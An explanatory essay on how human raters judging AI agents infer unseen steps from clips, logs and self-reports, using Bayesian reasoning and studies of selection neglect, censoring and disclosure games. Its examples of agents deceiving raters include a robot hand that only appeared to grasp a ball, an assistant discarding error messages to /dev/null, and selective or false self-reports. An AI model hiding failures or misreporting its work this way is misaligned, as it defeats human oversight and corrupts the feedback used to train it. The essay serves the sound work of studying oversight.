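# How human raters infer what happened off screen when judging agents

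## What raters do not see, and what a gap should tell them

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or moving a robot's joints. Many of its jobs can't be scored automatically, so developers ask people, called raters, to score the agent's work or pick the better of two attempts. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and the states they led to, and raters seldom see all of it. They see a video clip, a log, a few screenshots or a closing summary and infer the rest, so their scores depend on what they infer.

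In an often-cited case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people watch videos of its attempts and choose the better ones. The hand ended up between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the case and the team's remedy, which was to add thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) attribute the failure to raters sometimes believing that the hand was holding the ball and rewarding it for that.

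The mistake did damage because the ratings were also the training signal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to do what human raters score highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran it as a loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The agent acts, and a person compares two clips from its trajectories and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared. A separate reward model learns to predict those choices. The agent then adjusts its behaviour to maximise predicted reward, which produces new clips to compare. Nobody has to plan a trick, because the agent starts from random movements, and hand positions that look like grasps get more predicted reward than positions that don't.

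Christiano and colleagues allowed for bad ratings, but in ways that would not have helped here. They dropped every pair that a rater marked as incomparable, but a rater who is sure that the hand holds the ball has no reason to use that option. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This accounts for lapses of attention but not for a misleading camera angle, which pushes raters in the same direction every time.

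An off-screen step is any part of the trajectory that the rater does not see. A display rule determines what the rater sees, and it might be the position of a camera, the length of a clip or the settings of a logging tool. The formal term for this rule is the observation function, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) define in *When Your AIs Deceive You* as a function from states of the world to observations. They note that several states can yield the same observation. In the robot hand example, a ball in the hand and a ball behind the hand produced the same picture.

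### Where gaps come from

The most obvious reason for a gap is that the agent's full activity is too long to watch. Christiano and colleagues showed their raters clips of one to two seconds, the average answer took three to five seconds, and the feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions. To teach a simulated robot a backflip, OpenAI needed under an hour of a rater's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience. Such cuts are often not quite neutral. Christiano and colleagues picked the pairs of clips for which the predictions of several reward models differed most, which is a sensible way to learn from few questions but meant that the clips were not a random sample of what the agent did. Very short clips can also be hard to judge. With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level of the Atari game Qbert, and the researchers suspected that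 the short clips confused people.

Other steps leave no record a rater could look at. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT's web access. The model reads pages the user never sees, the user still clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on those clicks. Coding assistants also do much of their work in the background.

Raters can also miss a step that is displayed because they don't read it. Lang and colleagues consider logs of thousands of lines, and in one of their examples the agent makes matters worse by cluttering its output with verbose messages. Lang and Forré distinguish a rater who lacks access to the trajectory from one who has all of it but lacks the ability to judge it, as most people would with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. Skimming falls somewhere between, because the rater had access to the line and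 could have understood it. When raters who skim infer what happened, their own reading habits serve as the display rule, and they may not remember well what they skipped.

The agent's self-report is its own account of what it did, usually its final message. A ten-line report on four hundred actions has to omit most of them, and the agent chooses which. Lang and colleagues imagine an extreme case, in which a system manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. They exclude such cases from their mathematical model, which assumes that what the rater observes depends only on the state of the world.

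The most awkward gaps arise when the agent itself keeps information out of the record. In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs graphics drivers by typing shell commands. It can redirect error messages to /dev/null, which discards anything sent to it on Unix systems. A rater who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid the message from a failed installation. When a self-report omits something, the rater can check the log, but here the log omits the error too.

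Gaps with different causes can look the same on screen. Suppose a log contains nothing about tests. If a length limit removed everything after line 200, it removed passes and failures alike, so a rater can infer almost nothing from the gap. The gap is a good sign if the tool prints only failures, and a bad sign if the agent reports its passes but discards its errors. The rater needs to know whether the chance of a gap depends on what happened inside it. The log doesn't show this, so the rater has to know the tool, the agent or the people who set up the display.

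### What a silent log is worth

Bayes' rule gives the correct inference:

P(history | display) ∝ P(history) × P(display | history)

A history is one possible account of what the agent did, and ∝ means "is proportional to". For each history, the rater multiplies the probability they gave it before seeing the display by the probability that it would have produced exactly this display. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the results add up to 1. The display rule and every cause of a gap listed above affect the second probability.

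Take a rater who has to judge a coding agent and cares about the tests. Before looking, the rater gives 70% to "the tests ran and passed", 15% to "they ran and failed" and 15% to "they never ran". The log is silent. If the tool prints only failures, then a pass produces silence for certain, a failure never does, and tests that never ran produce silence too. The products are 0.70, 0 and 0.15. They sum to 0.85, and 0.70 divided by 0.85 is 82%. Other display rules lead to other answers from the same empty log:

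| Display rule | Ran and passed | Ran and failed | Never ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only failures appear | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Nothing about tests ever appears | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Passes appear, failures are suppressed | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Only failures appear, and heavy cuts keep one in ten | 71% | 14% | 15% |
| Even odds between "only failures appear" and "failures are suppressed" | 61% | 13% | 26% |

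Five raters could hold these five beliefs about the same log without any of them making an error. Their confidence that the tests passed would range from zero to 82%, even though they all see the same facts.

In the column for tests that never ran, the share never drops below its initial 15%, because such tests leave the log silent under every one of these rules. With a tool that prints only failures, a silent log raises the probability that the tests passed from 70% to 82%, but only by ruling out failure. The probability that the tests ran at all falls from 85% to 82%, so a rater who takes a clean log as a sign that the agent was diligent has the direction of the evidence wrong.

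For a rater who is unsure of the display rule, a silent log is also evidence about the rule. On these numbers, a tool that prints only failures is silent 85% of the time, while an agent that suppresses failures is silent 30% of the time. Silence therefore lowers the rater's probability of suppression from 50% to 26%. This reasoning is correct but a little uncomfortable, because one quiet log makes the rater less suspicious of an agent that might be hiding something. It also assumes that the agent announces its passes, since an agent that printed nothing in any case would always be silent.

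The robot hand fits the same formula. A hand grasping the ball and a hand in front of the ball would have produced the same picture, so the clip should have left the rater's odds between the two unchanged. Those prior odds shifted during training, because a hand in that position would have been an accident early on, but after many rounds of rewarded near-grasps it was what the agent did. The white lines worked by changing the display rule so that the two histories produced different pictures.

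Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the same tools to examine the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which fails as a general rule. If seeing some sign would make a rater more confident of a history, then looking for it and not seeing it must make the rater less confident. The rater's prior belief is an average of the two beliefs they might end up with, weighted by the chance of each, so if one is higher than the prior belief, the other must be lower. How far confidence falls depends on how likely the sign was to appear. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that it is sometimes legitimate to conclude that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, and that the textbook examples of this fallacy are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. The heavily cut log in the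 table provides a weak argument of this sort, because the absence of a sign there favours "passed" by only one percentage point.

To make these inferences, a rater needs sensible odds on what this agent tends to do and knowledge of the display rule. Lang and colleagues model a rater's belief as a set of probabilities over histories. They note that a person with that knowledge could form this belief by Bayesian updating, though their results do not depend on anyone doing so.

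### How people handle absence

The experiments below are about rules, rocks, charts and general knowledge, and none of them had people judging AI agents. That the results carry over to raters is a reasonable guess, but still a guess. They do make it hard to argue that people simply ignore missing information.

Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, studied a simple version of the problem, in which something has not happened so far and may either happen later or never happen. A Bayesian reasoner should ask how surprising the absence would be if the event were possible. Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely. If the event, where possible, occurs in a quarter of trials, then ten trials without it have a probability of about 6%, and belief in "never" should rise to 95%. If it would occur only once in fifty trials, ten trials without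 it are unsurprising, and belief in "never" should rise to just 55%. In two experiments, Hsu and colleagues varied how much an absence stood out and asked people to judge patterns in the data. People dismissed some absences as coincidence and took others as a real pattern, and their judgments were consistent with a simple Bayesian model.

Raters face this choice whenever they look at several trajectories. An agent that never asks for permission in ten sessions may have had no occasion to, or it may not ask even when it has occasion to. If Hsu and colleagues' finding transfers, raters should be able to tell these apart, provided they know roughly how often the occasion arises.

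An absence is harder to notice than a surprising event. *When something is missing* (Hsu, 2010) describes a negative exception as an event that the general rule allows but that never occurs. *Learning absence exceptions to general rules* (Hsu and Chater, 2009) uses the example of a man who never wears a brown tie. An observer can spot a surprising tie the day he wears it, but can notice that brown is missing only after seeing his other ties for weeks, and only with brown already in mind.

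People also consider who lacks the evidence. In Gentner and Collins (1981), *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, participants rated a statement as less likely to be true when someone knew nothing of it, and they were more certain of this judgement the more important the statement and the more expert the person. This is good reasoning, since an expert would probably have heard. It relies on what logicians call the closed-world assumption, which Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, explains as the assumption that a proof would have been found if one existed. Similarly, a rater may assume that they would have seen it if the tests had failed. That is true of a tool that prints only failures, but not of an agent that discards its errors. Expertise may make this mistake worse, because a senior engineer is better at recognising a failure on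 the screen but no better at detecting one that never appeared, and may feel entitled to more confidence in both cases.

The experiment most similar to the silent log is in *Selective sampling and inductive inference* by Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019). They asked 225 people online to imagine a robot collecting rocks on another planet, some of which contain a substance called plaxium. Everyone saw the same small rocks, all with plaxium, and then rated how likely larger rocks were to have it too. The groups differed only in the reason they were given for the sample. One group was told that the robot's claw was too small for large rocks, and the other that the robot took the first rocks to test positive on a plaxium-sensitive camera.

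Suppose half of all rocks are small, and large rocks are as likely to contain plaxium as small ones. With the camera, each find has an even chance of being large, so the probability of finding twelve small ones in a row is 1 in 4,096. The absence of large rocks is therefore strong evidence that large rocks lack plaxium. With the claw, all twelve finds would be small whether or not large rocks contain plaxium, so the same absence is no evidence. Hayes and colleagues represent this difference by adding a survivor function to Bayes' rule, equal to 1 for observations that can get through and 0 for those that cannot. Each hypothesis then spreads its probability over only the observations that could have got through.

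People followed the logic rather well. Those who had heard about the camera gave lower ratings to large rocks than those who had heard about the claw. As it should, the difference depended on sample size. After two rocks, when the run of small ones could easily be luck (1 in 4, on the same assumption), there was no clear difference between the groups. After six there was a large difference, and after twelve the statistical evidence for one was stronger still. This is strong, direct evidence that people can use a display rule, at least one that involves no deceit, when told what it is. However, Hayes and colleagues taught the rule firmly, requiring participants to answer every question correctly in a short test on the instructions before the first rock appeared.

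People reasoned less well when a relevant background fact was easier to miss. If large rocks are rare on the planet, their absence from the camera's sample should mean much less. Hayes and colleagues told 789 people that one size outnumbered the other by six to one. People used this a little, but they failed to connect it with the camera, since the difference between the camera and claw groups hardly depended on how rare large rocks were. Three variants of the experiment gave essentially the same result. People treated rarity as an alternative explanation for the gap only when the researchers raised the ratio to about 25 to one and added an extra screen picturing it.

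Participants also seem to have thought too little about what a filter had left out, an error that looks more worrying for anyone who rates agents. They knew that the camera picked out rocks with plaxium, so it would have passed over any small rocks without it, and the sample couldn't show how many of those there were. The Bayesian model accounted for these unseen rocks and gave less support than the participants did to the conclusion that small rocks in general have plaxium. Similarly, a rater who sees only runs chosen because they succeeded should consider how many similar runs failed.

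The rocks experiment came close to asking people about the missing cases. In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) tested whether people mention absences without being asked. They showed 100 people bar charts in which one entity had nearly everything in a single category, such as a country that got most of its energy from gas. They first asked only how the entity compared with the others. Something absent was mentioned in 31% of answers when the comparison was a world average, and in 50% when it was a few actual countries or regions. The researchers then showed the same charts again and asked what people would have expected to see that appeared to be missing or minimal. The figures rose to 88% and 91%, respectively. Ben Shoshan and colleagues conclude that people can reason about absence but mostly don't do so unprompted.

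The jump is probably real, but its size overstates how much the question helped. Every chart had something missing, and the question's wording gave that away. A language model coded the answers for any expression of absence, so the percentages do not measure whether people named the absence that mattered. The study also had no complete charts, so it could not show how often people invent a gap when asked to find one. A rater asked the same question about a complete log might well invent one.

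## Treating what is shown as the whole

Selection neglect means treating the visible part of the evidence as if it were a fair sample of the whole. Suppose a rater sees ten steps from a trajectory of two hundred, likes nine of them, and scores the agent as though 90% of all its steps were good. That score could be about right or badly wrong, depending on how the ten steps were chosen.

The experiments on this mistake come from economics and psychology. No participants judged AI agents, though in two experiments they judged how much work other people could do. In most experiments, participants knew the rule for what they were shown and earned more for accurate answers, so missing information or lack of interest is unlikely to explain their errors.

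### Averaging what is on the screen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) ran an estimation game at the University of Bonn. A computer draws six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, all equally likely, and the participant estimates their average. The participant first sees one draw, picked at random, and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. A computerised source then shows further draws, chosen according to that guess. If the guess is "above", it shows every remaining draw over 100 and leaves out the low ones, unless it needs a low one to reach its minimum of three draws. If the guess is "below", it does the reverse.

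Participants had to pass a test on these rules before they could start, so they knew that after a guess of "above", any missing draw was 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average.

In one of the eight tasks, the first draw was 150 and the source added 110, 150 and 110. Two draws were missing. Counting each of them as 70 gives the right estimate:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Someone who forgets the missing draws averages the four visible ones and gets 130. The median answer among the 74 people in this condition was 120. A control group of 38 had the same information, except that the screen showed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing draw. Their median answer was 110, and their answers were close to the correct figure in the other seven tasks too.

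Enke scores neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the visible draws. The mean was 0.49, but hardly anyone consistently made a partial correction. When Enke looked for the rule that best fitted each person's answers, 53% of participants followed one rule consistently enough to classify, and 87% of those either corrected exactly or neglected the missing draws completely. Participants who couldn't be classified were less consistent from task to task, but their answers also leaned towards neglect, averaging 0.35.

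If raters behave like this, a panel's average score depends heavily on how many neglecters it includes. Adding raters makes the average more stable but doesn't bring it closer to the truth.

Enke also had another 75 people do six extra tasks first, and after each round told them the true average and what they would have earned. They still neglected the missing draws as much as everyone else. In an earlier version of the experiment, people saw the estimates of two other participants who had the same draws, and they largely stuck to their own. Teams that train raters by having them compare scores, or by showing them the right score afterwards, should probably not count on either to fix this error.

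### Forgetting the unseen draws

A person might neglect missing draws because they can't work out the draws' values or because they don't think about them at all. Enke's evidence mainly supports the second explanation. When asked for the average of ten draws that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% of people answered correctly, which shows that they could do the hardest part of the correction when prompted.

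Enke also ran a version without biased selection. The target was the average of eight draws, and people saw four of them, chosen at random. The best guess for each missing draw was 100, so if the four visible draws averaged 130, the best estimate was (4 × 130 + 4 × 100) / 8, or 115. Many people again answered with the average of the draws they saw, and the pattern of neglect was statistically indistinguishable from the original. Since there was no biased selection rule to misunderstand, these people seem to have left the missing draws out of the problem entirely.

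This result is easy to overlook when raters judge agents from random excerpts. A random excerpt is fair but small, so a rater who knows how such agents usually perform should adjust the score towards that usual level. A rater who averages only the visible steps will rate the agent too high after a good excerpt and too low after a bad one.

People neglected the missing draws more when the visible numbers were harder to work with. Enke compared a version in which every draw was 70 or 130 with one in which the high draws were awkward numbers such as 104, 128 and 136. After a guess of "above", every missing draw was a 70 in both versions, so the correction was equally easy. In one task, people saw 130 four times in the simple version, and 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the complex one. Neglect averaged 0.13 with the simple numbers and was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the awkward ones, although people spent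 longer on them. Keeping the awkward numbers but cutting the draws from six to two reduced neglect by a similar amount. Apparently, the effort of processing the visible numbers kept people from thinking about the missing ones. A rater reading a dense technical log has much more to process than four numbers, so one would expect more neglect there, though Enke did not test this.

Finally, Enke added a reminder, at the end of the instructions and on the answer screen, to pay attention also to the draws that the source had not shown. With the reminder, mean neglect was 0.30 instead of 0.50 and the median was 0.10 instead of 0.50, which Enke describes as a reduction of about half. The reminder contained nothing that participants did not already know, so many of them must have simply not thought of the missing draws. Some neglect remained, which suggests that others did think of the missing draws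 but corrected for them wrongly. Participants also knew the average value of a missing draw, so a reminder could help them more easily than it could help raters, who have no such value for an off-screen step in a real trajectory.

### When the record stops at a limit

Some records show that something is missing. In censored data, for example, values beyond a limit are recorded only as having reached it. A newsstand owner who stocks 500 papers and sells out learns that demand was at least 500, and knows exactly how often the papers sold out. People might account for such obvious gaps better than for hidden ones.

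*Biased Judgment in Censored Environments* (Feiler, Tong and Larrick, 2013) found that people still rely too heavily on the recorded values. Feiler's doctoral dissertation, *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments* (2012), describes the designs in detail. In one study, 108 undergraduates who had taken a statistics course saw a newspaper company's sales for each of 30 days and whether it had sold out that day. They estimated average demand, which was really 575. Feiler varied the stock so that the company would sell out on about a quarter, a half or three quarters of the days.

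| Days sold out | Typical stock | Expected average of recorded sales | Participants' average estimate | True average demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 643 | 560 | 568 | 575 |
| 50% | 575 | 535 | 548 | 575 |
| 75% | 507 | 492 | 530 | 575 |

The third column, which follows from the stock and the spread of demand, is roughly what someone who ignored the sell-outs would answer. Participants corrected for the sell-outs, but only by about a third to a half as much as they needed to. The records held enough information for a full correction, since a standard statistical formula applied to the same 30 days gave estimates that did not differ significantly from 575. Participants' estimates did not improve noticeably over the 30 days.

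Feiler, Tong and Larrick list three conditions that make the bias worse. The first is heavier censoring, as in the table. The second is more variation in the underlying values, because the limit then hides more of the extreme cases. The third is a limit that changes. When the stock shifted randomly by up to 25 papers a day, people corrected by about 17 papers less than when it stayed the same. Feiler's explanation is that a fixed limit produces many identical entries, which people notice. By the same reasoning, a rater should find it easier to notice a viewer that always cuts logs at line 200 than one that cuts them wherever it runs out of space.

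The error came from people's beliefs about demand. In a second study, 76 business students decided how many papers to stock. Those who knew the true average ordered sensibly even when sell-outs hid some of the demand. Those who had to learn it from censored sales underestimated it by about 28 papers and ordered about 31 too few. In a third study, with 147 MBA students, Feiler asked one group to estimate actual demand each day and write it down. Their final estimates were about 12 papers too low, compared with 38 for those who weren't asked. This worked much like Enke's reminder, except that it made people estimate the demand they hadn't seen.

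Censoring also biases people's guesses in a predictable direction. They guess too low when the limit cuts off high values and too high when it cuts off low values. Whether this raises or lowers an agent's rating depends on what the number measures. For example, if a test tool stops at the first failure, the record shows only that at least one test failed. A rater who treats this as exactly one failure will be too lenient with an agent that would have failed thirty. But if the record shows only that the agent completed the task, the rater will tend to underrate an agent that could have done something much harder.

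A fishing game shows how the low guesses can lose people money. Feiler had 39 students catch fish one at a time from a simulated pond. Each red fish earned them money, but a single blue fish ended the trip and erased its earnings. Anyone who stopped early to keep the money didn't find out when the blue fish would have come. The pond held 24 fish, but these students guessed 19 on average, and on the trips they chose to end, they stopped after about nine casts. Students who did learn when the blue fish would have come guessed 25 and stopped after about twelve. Someone who halts an agent whenever a run starts to look risky is in a similar position, because they never see how many of those runs would have ended well.

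### Underrated workers

Feiler's experiments on employees come closest to rating an agent. In the first, 20 people solved word-search puzzles, and Feiler used their recorded times to build a series of work periods for each person. Another 48 people played managers and estimated each employee's average time. Some managers saw every time. Others saw the exact time only when the employee missed a deadline, which was set at that employee's own average. When the employee met the deadline, these managers saw only that the work had been finished by then.

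Managers with the full record were right on average. Those with the deadline overestimated the time needed by 9 seconds, when the true average across employees was 84 seconds. They had explicit instructions not to simply average the times they could see, but their estimates were only 1.8 seconds more accurate than that average would have been.

Managers overestimated erratic employees' times by about 11 seconds, compared with 7 for steady employees, because they saw slow days in full but saw every fast day only as "done by the deadline". Under the deadline, they also ranked erratic employees too low 41% of the time and too high 27% of the time, while for steady employees the figures were 22% and 38%. If this carries over to agents, a display that reports either "finished within budget" or the exact overrun will make an erratic agent look worse than a steady one that is no better on average.

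In the second experiment, 22 people judged three employees who had each received 66 tasks a day. On average the employees could manage 62, 66 and 70 tasks. People underestimated all three, by 1.3, 2.3 and 3.3 tasks respectively, and so underestimated the best worker the most. They put the gap between the best and the worst at about 6 tasks, when it was really 8. The sample was small, but the result makes sense because when everyone gets the same moderately easy work, good performers finish everything more often, and the record then shows less of what they can do.

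The same problem arises when two agents both complete a set of easy tasks. Harder tasks would help, because failures show an agent's limits. Feiler mentions a similar practice at the chipmaker Intel, where staff set their own objectives but are expected to meet only 80% of them. An employee who meets nearly all of them has probably aimed too low.

### Learning from runs that somebody liked

Raters also bring expectations from runs they have seen before, which may be a selected set. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) studied this in *Everyday econometricians* with an investment game. A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22, and each investor sees only one die before deciding whether to invest. Investors can also consult a database of past projects, but in the main condition it includes only projects in which two other players, who each saw a different die, both invested.

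An investor whose die shows 6, for example, succeeds only if the other two dice add up to 16 or more, which happens 15% of the time. Investing costs 1 euro and a success pays 3.40 euros, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 29%. The investor should therefore decline, and should invest only on a 9 or a 10.

If the other players invest only when their own die shows 6 or more, every successful project of this kind gets into the database, because two dice can't reach 16 unless both show at least 6. But only half of all such projects get in, and the ones left out are all failures. The success rate in the database is therefore 30%, twice the true rate and just high enough to make the investment look worthwhile.

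Participants had a full description of the dice and could have ignored the database, but Barron and colleagues found that they relied on it heavily and invested too much, as if they were optimists by nature. The bias disappeared when all the players looked at the same die. It got worse when the researchers replaced one of the other players with a computer that knew all three dice and invested only in successes, because this better selection made the database more misleading for everyone who took it at face value. In a second experiment, which used a simpler task without interaction between players, an overwhelming majority were at least partly naive. People were less naive when the process behind the data was simpler, but substantial naivety remained.

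The analogy with agents is fairly direct. Suppose engineers stop a coding agent whenever its plan looks poor, and a rater learns from the completed runs how often certain plans work. The rater will overestimate how often those plans work, and more so if the engineers are good at spotting bad ones.

In that game, people had to work out how the selection affected the data. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, made that effect much more obvious. They showed people one founder from each of five successful companies (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp). One group saw founders who had graduated from college, and another saw founders of the same companies who had dropped out. People then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar startup.

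The analysis covers 1,317 people who had passed a set of checks. Those who saw examples had confirmed that the researchers chose the founders in them for being graduates, or for being dropouts, and that the bet concerned new founders from a representative database. Examples chosen this way give no evidence about whether graduates or dropouts do better, so people who saw graduates should have bet the same way as people who saw dropouts. Instead, 87% of those who saw graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples.

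The bonus was one dollar, and the odds of winning it were 1 in 500 whichever founder people chose, so they had little to lose by betting carelessly. But about four in five of those who saw examples said they were at least fairly confident in their bets, and many made up reasons for the pattern, although Lifchits and colleagues had offered none. Among people who gave such an explanation, 85% of those who had seen graduates explained why graduates succeed, compared with 38% of those who had seen dropouts.

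This gives raters reason to be careful with demonstration videos and sample runs. A person can know they are watching highlights and still come away with a higher opinion of the agent. No one with a particular stake in the answer chose the examples here, and further problems arise when an interested party withholds information.

### When people do allow for the gap

People can avoid selection neglect, as the rock-collecting experiment showed. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, found that whether people avoid it depends a good deal on how precisely they know the selection rule.

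Each participant had a virtual urn with 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, each equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back. It showed every red ball but only about one in ten of the blue ones. Participants then guessed how many red balls the urn held and said how confident they were. They were split into three groups of 62. One group knew the exact rule for which balls were shown, another knew only that some of the five draws stayed hidden, and the last did not know that anything was hidden.

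The display heavily favored red balls. With 40 red balls in the urn, the screen showed an average of 2 red balls and 0.3 blue ones per round, so about 87% of the visible balls were red. Even with only 10 red balls in the urn, about half of the visible balls were red. Participants who assumed the visible balls were representative of the urn would therefore guess 60 far too often.

People who knew the exact rule guessed 60 in 31% of cases, close to the one third that would be right on average. Those who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed it in 53% of cases, and those who knew nothing about hidden draws in 57%. The difference between these last two groups was too small to count as reliable, so being told that something was missing hardly helped when people didn't know what. A rater who sees a label such as "excerpt" or "log truncated" also learns only that something is missing.

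Participants' confidence did not indicate the error either. It was about the same in all three groups and tended to rise over the ten rounds, while guesses of 60 became more common in the two groups that did not know the rule. Many of these people saw screens full of red balls and knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Having taken statistics courses made no difference. Participants who scored as more reflective on a test with trick questions were, if anything, more likely to overshoot, because they followed the visible proportions more consistently.

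López-Pérez and colleagues add, in people's defence, that someone who sees only one or two balls per round might reasonably conclude that the computer is showing few balls without any slant. If they also overestimate the number of red balls, the evidence can keep confirming this mistaken view. But people whose urns held 60 red balls could not overestimate the number, so the growing evidence should have made them suspect a slant, yet their guesses showed no sign that they did.

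López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that these participants coped with a known rule, when so many of Enke's did not, because their task was easier. The design supports this explanation. Participants could see every red ball and knew the total number of draws, so they only had to divide the number of red balls by the total. Enke's participants had to assign a value to what they had not seen and then average six numbers, and they too made few errors when the numbers were simple. The comparison is imperfect because López-Pérez and colleagues ran each of their three conditions in a single session. Still, people seem to correct well when they know the exact rule and the correction is easy, and raters of agents seldom have either advantage.

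People sometimes fill in missing data without being told to. *Censor Detection*, a conference talk by Hayes, Connor Desai and Kemp (2021), reports an experiment in which people saw a chart of online ratings for a new restaurant and were asked to draw the chart for a larger set of ratings. People were more likely to add ratings where the sample had very few, for example at one star, or where its shape was not what they expected. A model that averages people's prior expectations with the visible sample fitted their charts best overall, better than a Bayesian model that allowed for censoring. Connor Desai, Kemp and Hayes (2023) report similar behaviour in a paper of the same name, where the averaging model fitted better than the Bayesian one for some shapes of sample.

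A strange-looking gap can prompt raters to allow for missing information even when nobody has told them that anything is missing. They fill the gap partly with what they expected to see, which helps only if their expectations were right. An experienced engineer might be suspicious of a log with no errors in four hundred steps, while a newcomer might think it shows excellent work.

### How neglect would show in agent ratings

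A rater who neglects selection gives an excerpt the same score no matter how it was chosen. Suppose a trajectory has 100 steps, and a rater thinks there is a 50% chance that all of them are sound and a 50% chance that 20 are faulty. The rater then sees ten steps, all sound. If the ten were chosen at random, there was just under a 10% chance of this happening with 20 faulty steps in the trajectory, so the rater's confidence that the whole trajectory is sound should rise from 50% to about 91%. If a tool picked the ten best steps, all ten would be sound in either case, and confidence should stay at 50%. Two groups of raters who see the same ten steps but are told they were chosen in these different ways should therefore give clearly different scores.

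People passed a test of this kind in the rock-collecting experiment, after being carefully taught the rule, but failed one in a 1980 study by Hamill and colleagues, which López-Pérez and colleagues describe. Participants in the 1980 study learned about a single welfare recipient, and the case changed their view of welfare recipients in general by the same amount whether the researchers called it highly typical or highly atypical.

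Scores may also be equal because some raters distrust every excerpt and mark them all down. Adding a group that sees the whole trajectory would help distinguish this distrust from neglect. If raters shown a hand-picked excerpt give the agent much higher scores than that group does, and telling them the excerpt was hand-picked does not lower their scores, neglect is the likelier explanation. Having raters confirm that they have read the display rule does not show that they apply it, since Lifchits and colleagues' participants confirmed theirs and still bet in line with the examples.

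## Too little suspicion when the party being judged chooses what to show

In Enke's experiment, the computer that hid draws had nothing to gain when people forgot about them. A restaurant that doesn't post its poor hygiene grade does gain when customers overlook the omission. Customers who know this can treat a missing grade as a sign of a poor one, because the restaurant would probably have posted a good grade. Economists study such situations as disclosure games, in which a sender knows how good something is and either reveals it or stays silent. A receiver then guesses how good it is. The sender benefits when the guess is high, and the receiver benefits when it is accurate.

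In theory, a sender gains nothing by withholding information if the receiver is suspicious enough. People in experiments are suspicious, but on average not suspicious enough. Nobody in these studies judged an AI agent, and agents differ from restaurants in ways that are relevant here.

### Why silence should mean the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the classic argument in 1981. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, each level is equally likely, and at first every sender stays silent. The receiver can't tell them apart and guesses the average, 3.

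1. A sender with a 5 can raise the guess from 3 to 5 by disclosing, and does so.
2. Silence now covers levels 1 to 4, which average 2.5, so a sender with a 4 gains by disclosing.
3. Levels 1 to 3 remain, with an average of 2, so a sender with a 3 discloses.
4. Levels 1 and 2 remain, with an average of 1.5, so a sender with a 2 discloses.
5. Only level 1 remains. The receiver guesses 1 after silence, and a sender with a 1 can't do any better by speaking.

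Economists call this process unravelling. It assumes that senders cannot lie, that disclosing is free, and that the receiver knows the sender has the information. It also assumes that receivers follow the reasoning to the end and that senders expect them to.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed slightly. Unravelling can still happen when disclosure has a small cost, and *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that it fails only if paying that cost would leave some senders worse off than being taken for the worst sender. Doubt about what the sender knows is a bigger problem. If some senders have nothing to disclose, a sender with bad news can pass for one of them, a point that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye.

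Suppose, for example, that half of all senders don't know their own quality, and that these senders average 3. Senders who know they have a 1 or a 2 will then stay silent too, and the average quality of silent senders is (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7, or about 2.6. A receiver who guessed 1 would be far too suspicious. The correct guess is always the average quality of the silent senders, which equals the worst level only if all the assumptions hold.

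### What people guessed after silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, built a laboratory game in which all the assumptions about the sender held. They had 324 people at Harvard Business School play it in pairs for 45 rounds, with new random partners each round. The computer picked a number from 1 to 5 and showed it only to the sender, who could report it truthfully or withhold it. The receiver saw either the number or a blank space, and knew that a blank meant the sender had chosen not to report. The receiver guessed the number to the nearest half.

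The receiver earned 110 points for a perfect guess. A guess that was off by one earned 20 points fewer, and the penalty grew disproportionately for larger misses. The sender's payoff followed the same formula but depended on how far the guess fell short of 5. Both players knew this.

In one group, participants kept the same role throughout and never learned the result of any round. In a second group, participants also got no feedback, but the computer randomly reassigned their roles each round. In a third group, participants changed roles too, and after each round they learned the true number, the receiver's guess and their own payoff.

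| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who disclosed a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Senders who disclosed a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who disclosed a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who disclosed a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who disclosed a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
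| Guess that senders expected after silence | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.62 |

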